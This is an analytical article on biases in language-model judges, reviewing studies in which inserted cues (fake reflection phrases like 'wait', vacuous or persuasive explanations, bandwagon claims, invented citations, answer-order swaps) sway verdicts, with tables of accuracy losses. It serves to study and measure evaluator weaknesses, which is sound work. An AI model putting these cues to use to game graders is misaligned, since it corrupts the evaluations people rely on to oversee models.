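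o1-mini also accounts for the 8-point loss that the follow-up attributes to self-reflection. It fell from 99% to 20% in that test, while the other nine reasoning models averaged 65% before and 66% after. THEATER also tried a warning against superficial reasoning, and in chemistry the two prompts raised reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 10 points when a phrase was present. The NeurIPS abstract reports gains of up to 12% on factual tasks and 1% to 3% on preference tasks.

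The longer passages had larger effects. The first row below is only a rough baseline, because the right answer always came first in that test, while the answer order was random in the tests with passages.

| Passage after both answers | Truthy-DPO, standard | Truthy-DPO, reasoning | Chemistry, standard | Chemistry, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 63% | 78% | 76% |
| Shallow reasoning | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
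| Deep reasoning | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| Fake reflection | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

In chemistry, reasoning models lost about half as much as standard ones. On Truthy-DPO the two groups lost about the same, except that reasoning models lost slightly more to shallow reasoning. The follow-up calls shallow reasoning the most damaging cue, but it contains hardly any reasoning. It was generated from a prompt for "a vague appeal to authority, popularity, or general correctness", and the study's example, "Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited", combines an authority cue with a bandwagon cue. The judges lost 16 to 19 points to it on Truthy-DPO, close to the 17-point loss from the plain bandwagon cue in April. Fake reflection, which imitates a reasoning model's style most closely, did less harm there.

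### Reflection or retraction?

The short phrases did lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because correct conclusions often follow words like "wait, let me think" in training data, so models learn to treat what follows as correct. They also examined R1's and QwQ-32B's reasoning and argue that the phrases make a judge sound more certain and express fewer doubts.

The three published traces for the short phrases don't show this happening. In the first, R1 rejects the false claim that the deep web is mostly illegal, with or without "wait". In the second, QwQ-32B chooses the same correct answer both times, and its verdict changes from B to A only because the two answers swapped places between runs. The judge seems to change its choice only in the third trace, where it moves to the answer that comes before the phrase, the opposite of the predicted direction.

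A simpler explanation is that the judge reads the prompt as a correction, because someone who writes an answer, then "wait", then a different answer is normally correcting the first one. That would be a sensible inference from a confusing text, not a special weakness for the look of reasoning. "However, on the second thought", which is close to an explicit retraction, was the most harmful phrase on average for both kinds of model, and "Let me think", which imitates deliberation without taking anything back, was the least harmful. The differences are only 1 to 3 points, so they support this explanation only weakly.

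Neither study describes a control with neutral text, such as "the next answer follows", in the same place, so the results cannot show whether the phrase's meaning affected the judges or whether any interruption would have done the same. The right answer also always came first in THEATER's short-phrase tests, so these tests cannot show whether a phrase pulls judges towards the later answer or just confuses them. A pull should raise accuracy when the right answer comes second, whereas confusion should lower it in both orders.

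### Does form or content persuade?

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, included the kind of control that the "wait" tests lack. They gave 14 image-reading judges a picture, a question and a single proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Because the prompt contained only one answer, there was no earlier answer to retract. The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation attached to it. Some explanations were plausible arguments for the answer. A "vacuous" one consisted of empty phrases about "carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors", and a mismatched one came from a different question.

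| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Plausible explanations made judges accept more answers of both kinds. To separate leniency from poorer judgement, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let $W$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, $R$ the share of right answers that it rejects, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

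$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(W) + z(R)\right].$$

$d'$ measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and $c$ measures how strict it is. When these formulas are applied to the table's averages, $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while $d'$ goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Judges became much more lenient but no worse at telling good answers from bad. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of the effect.

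The vacuous text, which imitates deliberation but contains none, made judges slightly stricter. Style also made little difference among the plausible explanations. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and how rhetorical they sounded did not correlate with how much they swayed the judges. When the writer could see the image, the "reflective thinking" technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, the same as the average for all 41 techniques.

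This is good evidence that an explanation persuades mainly by supporting the answer, but we can learn little from it about reasoning judges, because the researchers set each judge's reasoning to the lowest level available. Plausible explanations failed to make two of the judges more lenient. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned slightly more than the others because its lowest setting is higher. The other was GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off, so Gemini's extra reasoning may not explain its result. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

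Being able to solve the question helped the judges only partly. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly by themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to about 77%. This drop was roughly half the one that the same kind of explanation caused on the main set.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) report a larger effect of form in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They showed judges another model's reasoning along with its answers to factual questions and maths problems. Weak judges often accepted a wrong answer simply because fluent reasoning came with it. Strong judges used the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but chains that looked good still misled them. In controlled experiments, both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the chain affected the verdict.

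The two results are compatible if fluency helps an argument that has some content and does nothing for an empty one. Cai and colleagues' vacuous explanation was the most fluent they used by a standard measure of how predictable a text is, although human raters found it the least readable. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even trivial text can mislead a judge. A long reasoning chain is also harder to judge than a stray "wait", because the chain may contain real evidence and the judge has to decide how much of it to believe.

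## Tests of reasoning judges from September 2025 to November 2026

The April 2025 study compared R1 with V3, which share a base model but were trained differently, so a gap between them could come from the training rather than the reasoning itself. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba that can run with thinking on or off. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the main change is whether the judge writes out its reasoning first.

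The bias tests used the 4-billion-parameter version and 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Consistency in the table is the robustness rate under an order swap or a bandwagon cue. All figures are percentages.

| Category | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, on | Order consistency, off | Order consistency, on | Bandwagon consistency, off | Bandwagon consistency, on |
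|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1 | 96.1 | 76.4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 95.5 |
| Average | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 91.8 |

Thinking raised average consistency in all six bias tests, but most of the gain under order swaps came from maths and code, and there was none on ordinary chat. Thinking also raised accuracy on maths and code from 77% to 96%, which limits how often verdicts can flip, because when a verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. With accuracy $A$ over both orders, the share of flips can be at most $2(1-A)$, which is 8% here. R1's resistance to cited experts in maths and chemistry seems to have a similar explanation, since the judge could work out those answers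 itself.

Jayarao and colleagues did not measure how often the judge changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Their distraction test gives a rough idea, because a remark about volunteering at an animal shelter should have little effect. The remark changed 10.8% of verdicts with thinking off and 6.2% with thinking on. The bandwagon cue changed more verdicts than the remark did, but only by 2.6 percentage points with thinking off and 2.0 with it on, so much of the improvement on the bandwagon test may just reflect a judge that is more consistent in general. For answer order, the difference from the remark fell from 5.8 points with thinking off to 2.5 with it on, which looks more like a real reduction in bias. The sampling settings also differed slightly between the two modes.

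This is the cleanest test of reasoning in a judge so far, but it covers only small versions of Qwen 3. The version with 0.6 billion parameters stayed below 50% accuracy on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on, so a judge needs some ability before thinking helps it in those categories. Qwen 3 was also trained in both modes, so it is not quite a standard model even with thinking off. The test therefore measures the effect of writing out the reasoning, but not the effect of training a model to reason.

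### Does longer reasoning add bias?

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that position bias grew with the length of the reasoning in twelve of thirteen configurations. This is compatible with the previous result because it compares long and short chains from one model, rather than thinking with no thinking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that changing the order of the answers flips 10% of verdicts on easy questions and 40% on hard ones with thinking off, and 2% and 25% with thinking on. If the model also writes longer chains for hard questions, its long chains will be associated with more position bias than its short ones, even though thinking reduced the bias on both kinds of question. A truncation test can separate the effect of chain length from the effect of difficulty. The experimenter cuts one chain off at several points and makes the model answer from each. Because the question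 stays the same, its difficulty can't explain a preference for one position that grows as more of the chain remains.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' values distort their numerical estimates. In most models, longer reasoning went with less bias, the reverse of the position result. In Claude Opus 4.7, this held for eight of nine questions. However, the models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side that went against their values, so the bias was affecting the length. The paper warns against treating the pattern as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias.

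*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested the effect of thinking length directly in seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. It set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for the reasoning models (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded how many tokens the models used. In all four families, the reasoning model was no less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart, and no model's bias reliably fell as it thought for longer. However, these were general tests of cognitive bias and did not involve grading answers.

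Reasoning can also increase position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to give their reasoning before making economic choices made the estimated bias much larger in three. In the fourth, Qwen 3 8B, the bias reversed direction and grew. The choices also generally became less random, which may explain part of the increase. The test involved economic choices rather than verdicts on answers, but its result fits the Qwen 3 test, where thinking helped most when there was an answer to work out.

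### A second model as auditor

Some of the April 2025 team tried a different remedy, having a second model check the first. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave the second model the original prompt, including the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. They asked the second model for its own verdict without telling it that the prompt might contain a bias. In the main comparison, the first model was Qwen2.5-72B, a standard model, and it answered 50 questions from each of the four exam subjects in the April study. They tested the three earlier cues and added sycophancy, where the user states a preference for an answer.

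The table gives each model's accuracy with a cue present, both alone and as an auditor. Qwen2.5-72B alone scored 83.0% with the bandwagon cue, 66.5% with the authority cue and 65.5% with the user's opinion.

| Model | Bandwagon, alone | Bandwagon, auditor | Authority, alone | Authority, auditor | User's opinion, alone | User's opinion, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 88.7 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
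| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 71.5 |

The last three are newer models that can reason before answering. When the user's opinion was the only cue, they resisted it far better than the three standard models did, but after adding the bandwagon cue, the two groups were about equal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the models also differ in age, maker and general ability.

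Kimi-K2.5's results as an auditor are strange. With the bandwagon cue, it scored 87.5% alone, but the pair scored only 40% when it audited Qwen's answers. Repeating Qwen's answers would have scored 83%, so Kimi must have rejected Qwen's correct answer on at least 43% of the questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a bias and correcting another model's bias are separate skills. That may be true, but the audit prompt or an error in extracting the answers could also have caused such a large drop.

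The final system uses GPT-4o as the auditor for authority, bandwagon and distraction cues, and GLM-5 for sycophancy. On held-out questions it raised average accuracy from 0.805 to 0.884. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from sycophancy, where accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.87, and the rest from authority, where it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Bandwagon and distraction accuracy fell slightly. The system works only if the cue in the prompt is identified in advance. Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 0.886 over the four cues on the full set of questions, so replacing the judge, where possible, might work as well as auditing it.

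*Chain-of-Models* uses the same four preference datasets as the April study, but only to test sycophancy. It leaves out the other three cues because they "do not have a natural semantics on preference comparisons", where the right answer is a preference label and not a fact. This reasoning also counts against half of the April study, which applied those three cues to the same datasets.

The objection matters most for the bandwagon cue. If the right answer is whichever one people prefer, a claim that 90% of people prefer answer B is evidence about the right answer, and a judge is not obviously making a mistake by believing it. The large bandwagon losses in April therefore measure how far each judge deferred to the claim, which is still a fair way to compare R1 with V3, but they don't show that deferring was irrational. The objection also applies to sycophancy, which the paper kept. It is weak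 for the distraction cue, because weekend hiking plans are irrelevant to a preference too.

### Separating bias from error and chance

A related problem is that a judge can get a verdict wrong through ignorance instead of bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, takes 500 pairs of answers for each of twelve biases from a dataset with human preference labels, adds a cue, and uses a strong model to remove pairs where the cue changed which answer is better. It measures bias only on pairs the judge got right without the cue. They tested 11 judges that write their verdicts and 7 that output a score, and found significant biases that varied widely between judges.

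Starting from right verdicts does not remove chance, however, because some of them would change on an unchanged prompt too.

The benchmark's "Refl." column measures the effect of placing the April study's "wait, wait, wait" line between two answers, with the bias defined as a preference for the later answer. In the printed example the right answer comes first, as in THEATER's short-phrase tests, so a wrong verdict could again result from either a preference for the later answer or confusion.

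In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated nine of the CALM tests on seven model judges. They sent every original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Their measure of bias, the excess, is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate. This equals the share of verdicts that change when a cue is added minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated.

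The correction makes a real difference. Swapping the answers changed about 15% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, but repeating the same prompt changed 9%, which leaves an excess of 6 points. The subtraction slightly understates the effect, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused. If a cue changes a share $q$ of verdicts and chance independently changes a share $r$, the excess in a two-way choice is

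$$q(1-r) + (1-q)r - r = q(1-2r).$$

For Haiku, $r$ is about 0.09, so an excess of 6 points corresponds to a true effect of about 7.

The table shows the excess in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Of the five 2026 judges, only GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used hidden reasoning, both at low effort. All seven judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict.

| Judge | Reasoning | Order swapped | Bandwagon | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
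|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 3 (1 to 5) | 1 (0 to 2) | 32 (25 to 40) | 29 (21 to 36) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 1 (−1 to 3) | 5 (4 to 7) | 9 (2 to 15) | 35 (27 to 42) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | off | 3 (1 to 6) | 6 (4 to 9) | 14 (8 to 20) | 31 (23 to 39) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 6 (2 to 10) | 6 (3 to 9) | 12 (4 to 19) | 29 (21 to 37) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 6 (2 to 9) | 3 (1 to 6) | 12 (6 to 19) | 26 (18 to 35) |
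| GPT-4o | off | 21 (17 to 25) | 3 (1 to 5) | 12 (7 to 18) | 14 (8 to 20) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | off | 37 (32 to 42) | 15 (11 to 18) | 13 (8 to 18) | 7 (2 to 11) |

Lukassen and colleagues call a result a bias only if the whole interval lies above 5 points. By that rule, none of the 2026 judges has a position or bandwagon bias, and three have an authority bias when the citation is on the worse answer. But "no bias" is too strong a conclusion for most of the results that don't meet the rule. With the bandwagon cue, only GPT-6.1 Sol's interval lies clearly below 5 points, and the other four judges show small but statistically significant effects. Even so, the fall in position bias since GPT-4o is large and convincing.

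Reasoning doesn't explain that fall, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost no position bias with reasoning off. The two reasoning judges also weren't less biased overall. Their mean excesses over all twelve tests were 11.3 and 9.7 points, compared with 8.6 to 9.7 for the other three 2026 judges. Higher reasoning effort might change this, and the judges differ in much more than reasoning.

The same study also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer and write no text. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. The bandwagon cue changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 6% for Qwen itself. The difference may be due to the missing explanation, the extra training or the different request format, and the study's results can't separate these effects.

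### Citations in current judges

Authority is the cue that current judges handle worst. Every judge in the October test except GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer less often when it included an invented citation, which differs from the bias CALM described. The median 2026 judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 31% when the better answer had it.

This suggests another explanation for the April finding that citations did not hurt accuracy on preference tasks and sometimes raised it. In those tasks the citation always supported the wrong answer, so a judge that marks down answers with citations would have looked robust, or even improved. GPT-4o's accuracy on those tasks rose 5 points in April. In the October test, its accuracy rose from 62% to 75% when the citation supported the worse answer and fell to 48% when it supported the better one.

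Judges may be right to distrust these citations, one of which attributes to Nelson Mandela a comment on a quiz answer about a bird leaving its nest. But judges can favour answers whose citations look like ordinary sourcing. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, September 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that had the same content, adding source titles, sentence numbers or evidence blocks to one answer in each pair. The right verdict was a tie, which the judges could choose. On 200 pairs built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Added length did not explain the effect, and source labels alone produced much of it.

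The preference for cited answers seems to be strong only when the two answers are close in quality. In 100 other pairs, both answers were correct, but the cited one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the uncited answer in 91 of these pairs, and GPT-5.5, given a plain prompt, chose it every time. In a third set, the uncited answer was only slightly more specific, and the annotators mostly rated the two answers as tied. There, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time.

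Telling the judges to ignore citations worked, but stricter wording also made them declare ties where one answer was better. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose the better answer in 71.5% of the pairs with a missing step and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and they declared ties in nearly all the rest. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time. That prompt would have looked completely successful if the test had counted only wins for the worse cited answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish a calibrated tie, where people can't tell which answer is better either, from a tie declared when one answer is better.

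Their remedy uses two calls. The first rewrites each answer, without citation formatting, as a record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, and the second compares the records. The three judges then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of the pairs with a missing step, at more than five times the price of a single call. The first call does part of the judging by noting missing support, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the citation formatting.
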